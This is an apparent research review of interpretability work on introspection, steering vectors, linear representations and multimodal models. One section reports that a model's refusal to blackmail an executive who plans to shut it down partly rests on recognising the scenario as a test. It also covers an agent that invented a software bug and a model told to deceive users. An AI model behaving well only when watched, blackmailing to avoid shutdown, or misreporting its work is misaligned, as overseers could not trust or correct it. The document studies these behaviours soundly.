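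### Explanations without introspection

A strong injection may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The absence of false alarms in trials without an injection doesn't rule this out, because nothing in those trials would cause the bias. Correct answers to other questions during an injection don't rule it out either. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −5 for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and −10 for "Is Paris in Germany?". An injection that adds 5 to both raises the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 50 per cent on the question about thoughts, but only to 0.7 per cent on the question about Paris. The model would appear to detect the injection, and it would still almost always answer the question about Paris correctly.

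A proper control compares how much an injection shifts the log-odds of "yes" on the question about the injection and on unrelated factual questions. *Introspection or entropy* does this for open models. It argues that these models don't meet two conditions for introspection: that the report comes from inside the model and that the model represents its own state as such. A model that infers an injection from its effects on the output has not introspected, just as a person has not if they learn that they are angry only by looking in a mirror.

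Other tests on open models have produced conflicting results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tested a range of injection strengths and layers and found no case that met Lindsey's strict criterion. Above a certain strength, the model reliably named the concept, but the text was nonsense. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports partial introspection in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which could identify how strong an injection was but not its source.

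In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates with no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as the assistant it had been trained to be, so they attribute the ability largely to post-training. The accompanying post, *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, describes tests on Gemma 3 27B in which a judge model scored separately whether Gemma noticed an injection and whether it named the concept. The separate scores matter because steering alone can explain why a model names the right concept, but not why it reports an injection before naming anything.

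The same training can also hide the ability. Models learn to deny having thoughts or feelings, and may do so regardless of what their hidden states contain. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal directions, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar gap between hidden states and answers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's output denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, but the logit lens showed signs of detection in its intermediate layers. Adding an explanation of how a model might access its earlier hidden states raised sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Answers to unrelated control questions shifted less, which is evidence against a general shift towards answering "yes".

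The experiment also measured how much information the model's responses gave about which of nine concepts had been injected. The best result was 1.66 bits, 52 per cent of the maximum of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. This is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to three.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reassesses a year of this research. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how much trained denials affect the results, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The strongest candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine this way. Shiller argues that, because open models show similar behaviour for other reasons, those developers now have to show that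 their models are different.

The *Latent Introspection* result is hard to explain by a bias towards answering "yes", but it comes from one model and needs a helpful prompt. Even a clear success would show only that a model can report an artificial change to its hidden states, not that its everyday statements about itself depend on those states.

Researchers can also do the reverse, instructing the model in words and reading its activations with a lens. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The J-lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". This is evidence that the model itself produces the direction in an appropriate setting, which injecting the direction can't show.

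It is less clear how much control the model has. Merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-lens almost as often as an instruction to focus on it did. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but when the model was told that the concept was irrelevant, it appeared much less often than when it was merely mentioned.

### Removing the idea of a test

Steering can also remove a direction that is already present, which is closer to testing whether the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues did this in the blackmail scenario, where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took the words that the J-lens had shown on the six versions of the prompt and chose 28 tokens that indicate an artificial situation, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". They then removed these tokens' J-lens directions at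 every position in Sonnet 4.5's middle and later layers, except the last few layers.

They sampled 30 answers to each of the six prompts:

| | Normal model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of its answers, the altered model still declined to blackmail anyone, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The researchers conclude that recognising the test is one cause of the model's good behaviour here, but not the only one.

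The reviewer Anthropic invited to assess the paper is hesitant about this result because the intervention may only stop the model from writing certain words. A reasoning model reads its own text as it goes, so once it has written that the scenario is a test, it is more likely to behave as if it were one. Removing the directions could block that sentence and so change the model's behaviour without changing whether it recognises the test. The reviewer suspects that banning the words from the output would also make the model mention tests much less often.

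The reviewer still expects some real effect, because the normal model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. The published figures allow a rough check. About 52 of the normal model's 180 answers did not mention a test, compared with about 175 of the altered model's answers. If all 13 blackmail attempts were among those 175, the rate was 7.4 per cent. At that rate, we would expect about four attempts among the normal model's 52 answers, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent.

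This suggests that not mentioning the test does not fully explain the result. But the calculation treats the answers as independent, even though they come from only six prompts. The cases where the normal model did not mention the test may also differ in other ways. A better comparison would ban the same words from the output without changing any hidden state. Removing an equal number of unrelated word directions would show whether general damage to the model contributes.

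Before the intervention, the model typically called the scenario "clearly a test of my ethics". The list of tokens contains "testing" but not "test", so the intervention affected more than the exact words on the list. This is only weak evidence about what the intervention changed, because the directions for "testing" and "test" probably overlap.

A related experiment is less open to the objection. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interrupting it. The test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The model had to continue each transcript with a progress report, which a judge scored from 0 (openly admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real).

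The training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions of 176 words about ethics and reflection raised it again to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25, so it didn't make every model less honest. The trained model also wrote no explicit reflections that the removal could have blocked, though words such as "honestly" could still appear in its report. A second test, in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive users, gave less clear evidence. The removal raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

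### One direction, four behaviours

All these experiments treat a direction as representing one concept. In November 2026, Hewitt, at Columbia University, published two counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. They contradict its claims that a longer vector represents more of the same concept and that the sum of two vectors represents both concepts together.

In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction $v$ to steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. For example, adding $\alpha_1 v$ steers the model towards one task and not the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. The training rewards the desired responses and penalizes large changes to the model's predictions, using a penalty based on KL divergence.

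Hewitt trained two vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, that each steer a model well for their own task. Their sum steers the model toward an unrelated third task instead of combining the first two.

These results are less mysterious than they sound. A few of an MLP's nonlinear units are enough to produce both effects. Let $r$ be the amount of $v$ in the hidden state, and suppose the strengths of behaviours A and B are

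$$A = \max(0, r) - 2\max(0, r-1), \qquad B = \max(0, r-1).$$

Doubling the vector from $r = 1$ to $r = 2$ lowers A from 1 to 0 and raises B from 0 to 1, so one behaviour replaces the other.

For the sum, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the amounts of two vectors at right angles, and suppose a layer computes three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Formula | Only $v_1$ | Only $v_2$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $\max(0, r_1 - r_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
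| Y | $\max(0, r_2 - r_1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | $\max(0, r_1 + r_2 - 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A real model has many thousands of these units in every layer, and training can search for a vector that makes use of them.

Hewitt sees no reason to consider a difference in means or a sparse autoencoder feature more natural than a vector found by gradient descent. One objection is that the trained vector may exploit quirks that never arise when the model processes ordinary text, whereas a difference in means is computed from real hidden states. He replies that an average of high-dimensional states is also an odd object. Trained vectors also steer better and cause fewer unwanted effects. Hewitt invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

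One could measure how much ordinary hidden states vary along the vector. If all four strengths fall within the range found on normal text, the counterexample applies to states the model produces in normal use. If they fall far outside that range, the counterexample shows only how the model reacts to unusual states.

But this definition would also weaken much of the evidence for the hypothesis that concepts are directions. Ordinary steering often adds a vector whose length is a large fraction of the hidden state's, which can also take the state well outside its normal range. Anyone who dismisses Hewitt's vectors for this reason can't count successful steering at similar strengths as evidence for the hypothesis.

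### What remains of the linear representation hypothesis

Hewitt accepts that his experiments don't refute the weak version of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts. Probes and steering both work surprisingly well, and some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. He objects to relying on linearity as a general rule, especially for safety, because any intervention could have a complicated effect.

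Some concepts are easy to read with linear methods but don't combine by addition. Engels and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week in a ring. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which still points closest to Thursday. To reach Friday, one has to rotate the state instead of adding the same vector.

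Other behaviours may have no single direction, which is Braun's explanation for why some are so hard to steer. The weak version allows for this, but it also means researchers have to check each behaviour separately.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested statistically whether steering vectors encode concepts. If a vector encodes a concept, breaking it down into sparse autoencoder features should include that concept's feature among the strongest. Shukla tried this for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, with four steering methods and five layers. The right feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer.

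This is strong evidence that steering vectors and labelled features rarely match, but the mismatch has several possible causes. The vectors may work through directions unrelated to the concept, as the title suggests. The dictionary may divide a concept among many features, or its labels may be wrong, as Jørgensen and Hansen suspected of those in AxBench. The test would fail in all three cases, so the result is evidence against the combination of steering vector, dictionary and labels more than against the linear hypothesis.

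Linear behaviour at low strengths is not good evidence for the hypothesis either. If $F$ is the smooth function that the remaining layers compute, then for a small enough strength

$$F(h + \alpha v) \approx F(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian at $h$. This holds for any vector, including a random one. Doubling a small push roughly doubles its effect, and two small pushes roughly add up, whether or not the model represents anything along those directions.

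It is therefore informative to test how far the linear behaviour extends. Researchers can measure a vector's effect at half, full and double strength, and compare the effect of two vectors applied together with the sum of their separate effects. It also helps to score behaviours other than the intended one, because a test for negative sentiment alone would miss the other three behaviours that Hewitt's vector produces.

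## Reading and steering models that take images or speech

The experiments so far read and changed hidden states at text tokens. A vision-language model also has hidden states for parts of an image, and a speech model has them for short stretches of sound. These states have the same width as those for text, so lenses and steering vectors can be applied to them too. But the input at these positions isn't a word, so readouts and the effects of steering have a different meaning there.

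### How images and sounds become vectors

Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into square patches and computes a vector for each one. A projector, often a small MLP, converts these vectors to the width of the language model. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the text. If $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$ and $e_j$ is the embedding of text token $j$, the language model receives

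$$[\mathrm{proj}(v_1), \ldots, \mathrm{proj}(v_m),\; e_1, \ldots, e_n].$$

The projector may be the only part that needs training. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built nine vision-language models by training a projector on captioned images and leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged.

An encoder with 14-pixel patches divides a 336-pixel square image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, so a short question may come with fifty times as many image tokens as text tokens. Caption training computes the loss only on the words of the caption, so it doesn't directly require the hidden state at a patch to predict a word, although the output matrix is meant for predicting words.

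The image usually comes before the question, and tokens cannot attend to later ones. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the states at the image tokens therefore depend only on the image. A lens applied to these states shows what the model has extracted from the image, regardless of the question.

Speech models convert sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of audio codes. They have a token at every timestep, but each stands for only a fraction of a second of sound.

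A model that takes images can be steered in more places than a text-only model. A vector added in the encoder changes the visual features before the language model receives them. A vector added at the image tokens changes the scene that all later text tokens draw on, and a vector added at the text tokens changes how the model uses the scene or words its answer. In some models these stages overlap. Qwen3-VL, for example, feeds features from four encoder depths into several early layers of the language model, so new visual information can arrive after a change made in the first layer.

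### Decoding an image patch

To apply the logit lens to a patch, one passes the hidden state at the patch's position through the model's output step, as usual. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the result as a probability distribution over words that describe what the patch shows, such as "cat" or "bottle".

Krojer and colleagues argue that the output matrix is the wrong thing to compare a patch with, and that hidden states from ordinary text are a better match. Their method, LatentLens, has three steps:

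1. Run the language model on about three million image captions and store the hidden states of the words at eight layers.
2. Take the hidden state of a patch at any layer and find the stored states with the highest cosine to it, whichever layer they come from.
3. Read off the words at those positions, together with their captions.

For an image patch showing part of a building, one of the nearest states came from the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. Without the caption, a reader would probably take "stories" to mean tales rather than floors.

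They tested three methods on 15 models. They gave GPT-5 each image with the patch marked, along with the five best words from one method. GPT-5 counted the patch as interpretable if any of the five words named something visible in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image.

| What the patch is compared with | Interpretable patches |
|---|---|
| Hidden states from captions (LatentLens) | 68% |
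| Input embedding table | 32% |
| Output matrix (logit lens) | 24% |

The logit lens's average is low partly because the method usually works poorly in early layers, where it made fewer than a quarter of patches interpretable in each of the nine purpose-built models. In the three based on the language model OLMo, it made 60 to 80 per cent of patches interpretable at layers 24 and 30.

The 68 per cent is probably too high, because any one of five words could count as a match, even if it described something elsewhere in the picture. Captions also consist mostly of words for visible things, so a word drawn from one is more likely to fit a photograph than a token drawn from the whole vocabulary. The judge's agreement with human labels on 1,020 cases was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

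Image tokens at the input and in early layers were closest to text states from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. The projector seems to produce vectors that resemble the language model's representations of words it has already processed in context. This would explain why comparing these vectors with the raw embedding table works less well.

In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) compared image and text states from the same layer. They divided the states into 8,192 neighbourhoods and called a neighbourhood mixed if neither image states nor text states made up 80 per cent of it.

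| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 | 61 | 128 |

An image token can be far from the text states in its own layer and still point in a similar direction to text states from a deeper layer, so LLaVA's lack of mixed neighbourhoods at layer 8 is consistent with the LatentLens result. The early peak in Qwen3-VL fits its design, which feeds extra visual features into the early layers. A layer that works well for reading or steering one model may therefore work poorly for another.

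### Evidence that the model has but does not use

When a model gives the wrong colour for a traffic light, it may have failed to extract the colour or failed to use it. Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure how often each failure happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using more than 6,000 images with labelled colours, materials and shapes.

At each patch of the object, their detector uses logit lens ranks to calculate the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. Suppose the light is red and the lens ranks "green" 150th, "red" 300th, "blue" 900th, "yellow" 2,000th and "black" 5,000th. Three of the four competitors rank below "red", so the score is 0.75, even though every probability is close to zero. The detector combines the patch scores into one score per layer, and a logistic regression over all the layers predicts whether the evidence is present. A similar detector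 checks for the object itself. The best combined detector reached an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

The evidence became accessible at different depths depending on the model and the attribute, so no single layer was best for reading it. The detector found evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

An imperfect detector can inflate these figures, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. The detector misses some of these and correctly finds nothing in the rest, so

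$$P(\text{nothing found}) \;\geq\; (1-\mu)\,P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{evidence absent}).$$

The last probability is unknown, but one can make the evidence harder to see, for instance by blurring the object, and count how often the detector then finds nothing. If that rate is no higher than the unknown one,

$$\mu \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{nothing found})}{P(\text{nothing found after blurring})}.$$

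For example, if the detector finds nothing in 16 per cent of errors and in 70 per cent after blurring, the evidence was present in at least 77 per cent of the errors. The published lower bounds are 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

The bound depends on the assumption about blurring, which could be wrong. "Yellow" may rank highly for a patch that shows a banana because bananas are usually yellow, even if the model has not encoded that banana's colour. There is some causal support, however, because increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors with detected evidence twice as often as errors without it.

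In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in one respect, such as which of a truck's indicators is flashing. They trained linear probes on six small models. At a distance of five metres, InternVL3.5 named the correct indicator 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. A probe on its state at the last token before the answer was right 99.9 per cent of the time.

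Two versions of another model, VST, suggest that training can improve how a model uses information already in its internal representations. The version trained without reinforcement learning answered the indicator question correctly 58 per cent of the time, and the version trained with it 81 per cent. Probe accuracy was almost the same, at 98.1 and 99.7 per cent.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Qwen3-VL was always correct when the prompt listed "left" and "right" as possible answers. When the researchers removed the list and compared the probabilities of the two words, it was correct 52 per cent of the time. A better prompt may therefore be enough for a model to use some of the evidence it otherwise leaves unused.

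In other cases the information was missing, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. Probes on the last token reached only 61 to 67 per cent for a pedestrian's walking direction, and the models answered at about chance. Even the presence of a pedestrian was harder to read at 30 metres and beyond. Steering the language model cannot easily restore a detail that the encoder has lost.

### Steering against invented objects

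Vision-language models often mention objects that are not in the picture. If the right information is present but unused, a steering vector might lead the model to rely on it more. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, combine two kinds of vector, both added to the outputs of attention heads:

1. **Truthfulness vectors.** Sort questions about images into four clusters by meaning. Run the model on each image and question with the correct answer attached, then with a wrong one. Save every head's output at the last token and average the differences within each cluster.
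2. **A visual vector.** Use an object detector to list what is in an image. Run the model on the clean image with the sentence "The image depicts" and the true list. Then run it on a noisy copy of the image with an equally long list of absent objects, and subtract the second set of head outputs from the first.
3. **Noise reduction.** Keep only the main directions of variation, found by principal component analysis.
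4. **Choice by input.** When a new question arrives, compare its sentence embedding with the average for each cluster and pick the closest cluster's truthfulness vector.
5. **Steering.** Add the chosen vector and the visual vector, each with its own strength, to the heads where it is largest.

Step 2 changes both the noise in the image and the truth of the sentence, so the "visual" vector may also partly represent truthfulness.

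Yin and colleagues tested steering on LLaVA-1.5 and QwenVL, both from 2023. On four parts of MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, steering raised the combined score from 565 to 660 for LLaVA and from 587 to 633 for QwenVL, out of a possible 800. Choosing the vector based on the input gave higher scores than a single fixed vector on all four parts. On questions about position, QwenVL scored lower with the fixed vector than with no steering.

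For captions they used CHAIR, which has two scores. One is the share of captions that mention any absent object, and the other is the share of all mentioned objects that are absent. These are the results for LLaVA:

| Steering | Captions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 15.2% |
| Visual vector only | 42.4% | 13.2% |
| Truthfulness vectors only | 34.2% | 11.7% |
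| Both | 30.8% | 11.4% |

The truthfulness vectors account for most of the gain. Steering also raised LLaVA's accuracy on ViQuAE, a test of factual knowledge about images, from 43 to 56 per cent, so its effect extends beyond recognising what is in the image.

### What the hallucination scores measure

POPE, another common benchmark, asks whether an object is in the picture, and the object is absent half the time. Steering raised accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points on both models and both image collections. But a model can improve on this test by inventing fewer objects or by recognising more real ones. The published accuracy and recall, which is the share of present objects that the model confirms, are enough to separate the two:

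$$\text{wrong ``yes'' rate} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

| Images and model | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 72.8% → 86.6% | 10.0% → 13.0% |
| MSCOCO, QwenVL | 72.7% → 87.3% | 5.3% → 12.0% |
| GQA, LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1% → 87.5% | 22.5% → 17.0% |
| GQA, QwenVL | 71.4% → 83.5% | 16.4% → 14.7% |

Most of the gain came from recognising more real objects. On the MSCOCO photographs, steering made both models more likely to confirm an object that was not there, and QwenVL did so more than twice as often. Steering reduced this kind of hallucination on the other image collection, and accuracy rose on both.

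Caption scores have a different weakness, which is that they favour shorter captions. If each object a model mentions has a 5 per cent chance of being invented, 40 per cent of captions with ten objects will contain an error, but only 23 per cent of captions with five. The second CHAIR score partly corrects for this by dividing by the number of objects mentioned. It can still fall when captions get shorter if the model names the obvious objects first, because the shorter captions leave out the doubtful ones. A convincing result therefore also needs to include the length of the captions and the share of the objects in the image that they mention.

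Yin and colleagues compared their method with eight others for reducing hallucination, but not with simply telling the model to mention only what is clearly visible. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether steering is worth the extra work.

### Why one average vector fails across tasks

*MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why Yin and colleagues' fixed vector worked less well than vectors chosen according to the input. Chen, Cai and colleagues studied four tasks from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding: judging how two objects are placed relative to each other, counting objects, judging which of two objects is nearer to a third, and judging which is nearer to the camera. They grouped the examples within each task into five clusters and computed a steering direction for each cluster.

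The directions were often nearly at right angles to one another, with an average cosine of 0.03 for distance between objects and 0.06 for depth. The average of five vectors of equal length at right angles to one another has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ with each of them. The measured cosines between the clusters' directions and the overall average were similar, at 0.42 for distance and 0.36 for depth. Adding the average therefore pushes the model mostly in directions that a given example does not need.

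MAST, short for medoid-anchored subspace steering, works as follows:

1. For each of 128 examples per task, run the model with a correct and an incorrect answer, average the hidden states over each answer, and subtract the incorrect average from the correct one.
2. Group the examples by their hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer. Represent each cluster by its medoid, the real example closest to all the others. This gives 20 medoids for the four tasks.
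3. For a new question, find the three medoids whose end-of-question states are most similar to its own.
4. Average those clusters' steering directions, giving more weight to the more similar ones, and add the result at one layer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | Relation | Count | Distance | Depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.6 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 50.9 |
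| Random vector | 59.4 | 49.5 | 27.1 | 73.3 | 52.3 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 56.2 | 46.7 | 22.9 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| MAST with a single cluster | 49.4 | 43.3 | 14.2 | 51.3 | 39.5 |
| MAST | 79.0 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 99.6 | 68.0 |

The method clearly works because it chooses among clusters. MAST also simplifies the directions within each cluster, but leaving out this step lowers the average by only 0.3 points. An extension that weights the directions by task reached 76.1. Gains were much smaller on the stronger Qwen2-VL, which rose from 77.4 to 80.8, and on POPE, where LLaVA's accuracy rose by about one point.

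It is less clear that MAST improves vision. The distance questions offer two options, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. MAST's 39.6 is still below that. A score far under chance means the model picks the wrong option more often than the right one or writes answers that the scoring does not recognise. Some of the gain could therefore come from changing how the model picks or writes an option letter. Reversing the order of the options would help test this.

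Chen and colleagues' own control experiment adds to the doubt. They replaced the correct and incorrect answers with two instructions, one to ground the answer in the image and one to ignore it, and computed the vectors at the end of the question. Steering with these vectors lowered the average on a validation set from 47.3 to 22.0 per cent, and depth to 11.7 per cent. They limit the conclusion to this pair of instructions and these settings. Even so, if better use of the image were the whole explanation, a direction for "use the image" should have helped.

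### Moving concepts between images and text

Kachko and colleagues tested whether a concept found mainly in text can steer the model from an image token, and the reverse. They took the centre $\mu_k$ of a neighbourhood and moved hidden states part of the way towards it:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu_k.$$

At $\alpha = 0.8$, this replaces most of the original state, so it is a stronger intervention than adding a small vector.

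For each concept and strength, the model wrote eight continuations. A judge model rated each from 0 to 2 for the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, as in AxBench. Kachko and colleagues kept the best of 15 strengths for each concept and reported the median over concepts. These are their results for layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5:

| States changed | Source of the concept | Score out of 2 |
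|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | Mostly images | 1.307 |
| Image tokens | Mostly text | 1.244 |
| Text tokens | Mostly images | 0.921 |

Text concepts worked almost as well at image tokens as image concepts did, even though the same layer has no mixed neighbourhoods. Later layers can evidently respond to a text-like state in a position where they normally receive an image-like one.

The researchers used a plain grey image when they steered image tokens, so the experiment shows that a vector can supply a concept missing from the image, but not that it can override the content of a real photograph. Difference in means scored only 0.094 in the test with image concepts, but its vectors came from written sentences and may not suit image tokens well.

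The study does compare steering with a prompt that names the concept. In a human evaluation of 80 outputs, steering towards neighbourhood centres had a median score of 1.64, and prompting had 1.43. Prompting scored slightly higher than steering on LLaVA (1.84 against 1.81) but much lower on Qwen3-VL (0.91 against 1.43). These differences are uncertain because each method had only about 20 outputs.

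Theodoridis and colleagues used their probes' weights as steering vectors while the model described realistic scenes from the simulator. In one example, Ovis2.5 first described a person crossing a road near a red barn and cornfields. When they added the "no person" direction to the image tokens at the first layer, the model's description left out the person but still included the barn and cornfields.

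Steering to change whether a pedestrian was present worked in at least 94 per cent of valid cases for every model. Steering to change the number of traffic barrels from one to two worked in 43 to 71 per cent for five of the models. DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, was an exception. The number of pedestrians could be read from its hidden states, but steering changed the description in only 3 of 38 cases.

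These rates are somewhat inflated, because a case counted as a success if any of five steering strengths worked. They are still better than one might expect, given how badly Emneby and colleagues' most accurate probes steered. The matched images may explain the difference, because a probe has little else to learn from two pictures that differ only in the pedestrian.

### Knowing when to steer

If a picture shows three men, the question "What is the man holding?" has no single answer. A helpful model would ask which man the user means or answer for each of them. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this behaviour in three vision-language models by steering, prompting and combining the two.

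Steering alone had little effect. Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 3 per cent of ambiguous questions with steering alone, 44 per cent with an instruction alone and 92 per cent with both. But averaged over the models and two datasets, the combination produced the behaviour on 66.3 per cent of clear questions as well as 86.4 per cent of ambiguous ones.

AmbiSteer therefore uses a linear classifier on a hidden state to predict whether the question is ambiguous. The software adds the vector if the classifier predicts ambiguity and subtracts it otherwise. The unwanted rate fell to 17.0 per cent, while the wanted rate fell only to 73.6 per cent. Overall, the models behaved appropriately on 77.0 per cent of questions, compared with an average of 61.6 per cent for the instruction alone and 59.0 per cent for the instruction with constant steering. Steering improved overall behaviour only when the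 classifier controlled it.

A simpler system could use the same classifier to decide whether to include the instruction, without steering. The published comparisons do not include this system, but one can estimate its performance for Qwen3-VL on the clarification dataset, where the classifier is right 77.2 per cent of the time. If the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and the model never asks for clarification without the instruction, the simpler system would behave appropriately on about 65 per cent of questions. AmbiSteer did so on 73.8 per cent, so steering probably helps here.

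A model can ask or answer in the right form and still misread the image. In a hand check of 50 ambiguous questions per model, 9 to 16 answers covered several people or objects, as they should, but got facts about them wrong.

### A speech model that misses the start of an interruption

Full-duplex speech models listen and speak at the same time. At each timestep, they receive a piece of the user's speech and produce a piece of their own, which may be silence. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to study how one of these models, PersonaPlex, switches between listening and speaking, then used steering to correct a fault in the switching.

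While PersonaPlex was listening, its intermediate layers decoded to words that the user might say next. One user asked the model to explain the "pros and cons" of energy sources. After "their", the lens showed "own" and "pro", and after "and" it showed "con" and "cons". While the model was speaking, the lens showed words from its own reply instead.

Chang and colleagues turned this observation into two scores. If $u_{t+1}$ is the user's next audio token and $m_t$ and $m'_t$ are the audio and text tokens that the model produces now, then

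$$S_{\text{listen}}(t) = P(u_{t+1} \mid h_t), \qquad S_{\text{speak}}(t) = \tfrac12\big[P(m_t \mid h_t) + P(m'_t \mid h_t)\big],$$

where the probabilities come from the logit lens. In 100 ordinary exchanges, the listening score was high while the user spoke and dropped quickly afterwards, and the speaking score rose. The last few layers did not follow this pattern, because they have to produce the model's output at every timestep, even if it is silence.

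When a user interrupted the model mid-sentence, the listening score stayed low for seven or eight timesteps, or about 0.6 seconds. Without an interruption, it rose almost as soon as the user began to speak. Chang and colleagues call this delay state inertia.

To test whether the delay affected understanding, they wrote questions whose first word is essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" A model that misses "submarine" has no basis for answering no. They played these questions while the model was talking. A judge model checked whether the reply was correct and whether it mentioned the first word or a synonym.

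To correct the delay, Chang and colleagues took the separate set of ordinary exchanges and selected timesteps with a high listening score and a low speaking score, and timesteps with the reverse. The steering vector $v$ is the difference in means between the two groups, pointing from speaking to listening. When a detector notices that the user has started to speak, at time $t_0$, the software adds

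$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{t - t_0}{3}\right)v$$

for three timesteps. For PersonaPlex, $\alpha$ was 5.5, so the strengths were 5.5, 3.7 and 1.8. After about a quarter of a second the model was running normally again.

| Model | Measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Correct | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| | Mentions first word | 74% | 40% | 72% |
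| Moshi | Correct | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| | Mentions first word | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Correct | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| | Mentions first word | 29% | 16% | 24% |

In PersonaPlex and Moshi, steering restored more than 90 per cent of the lost first words. The gains in correct answers are less certain. Most percentages have a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so Moshi's gain of 12 points is just under two standard errors of the difference, assuming the two conditions are independent. Raon-SpeechChat answered more questions correctly with steering than when uninterrupted. This may be chance, or the vector may do more than remove the delay.

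With steering, the listening score also recovered immediately. This is weaker evidence than the replies, because the researchers built the vector from timesteps where that score was high, so adding it could raise the score without improving the model's hearing. The first words are better evidence because they come from questions that weren't used to compute the vector.

Prompting seems unlikely to remove a half-second delay, so steering may have a real advantage over it. The more relevant alternatives are to silence the model when the user speaks, or to replay the first half-second of the interruption once the model is listening. Steering did not harm the models' performance on a general test of full-duplex conversation, but it depends on a detector that responds to the loudness of incoming sound. In a noisy room, the detector could make the model listen when nobody has spoken to it.
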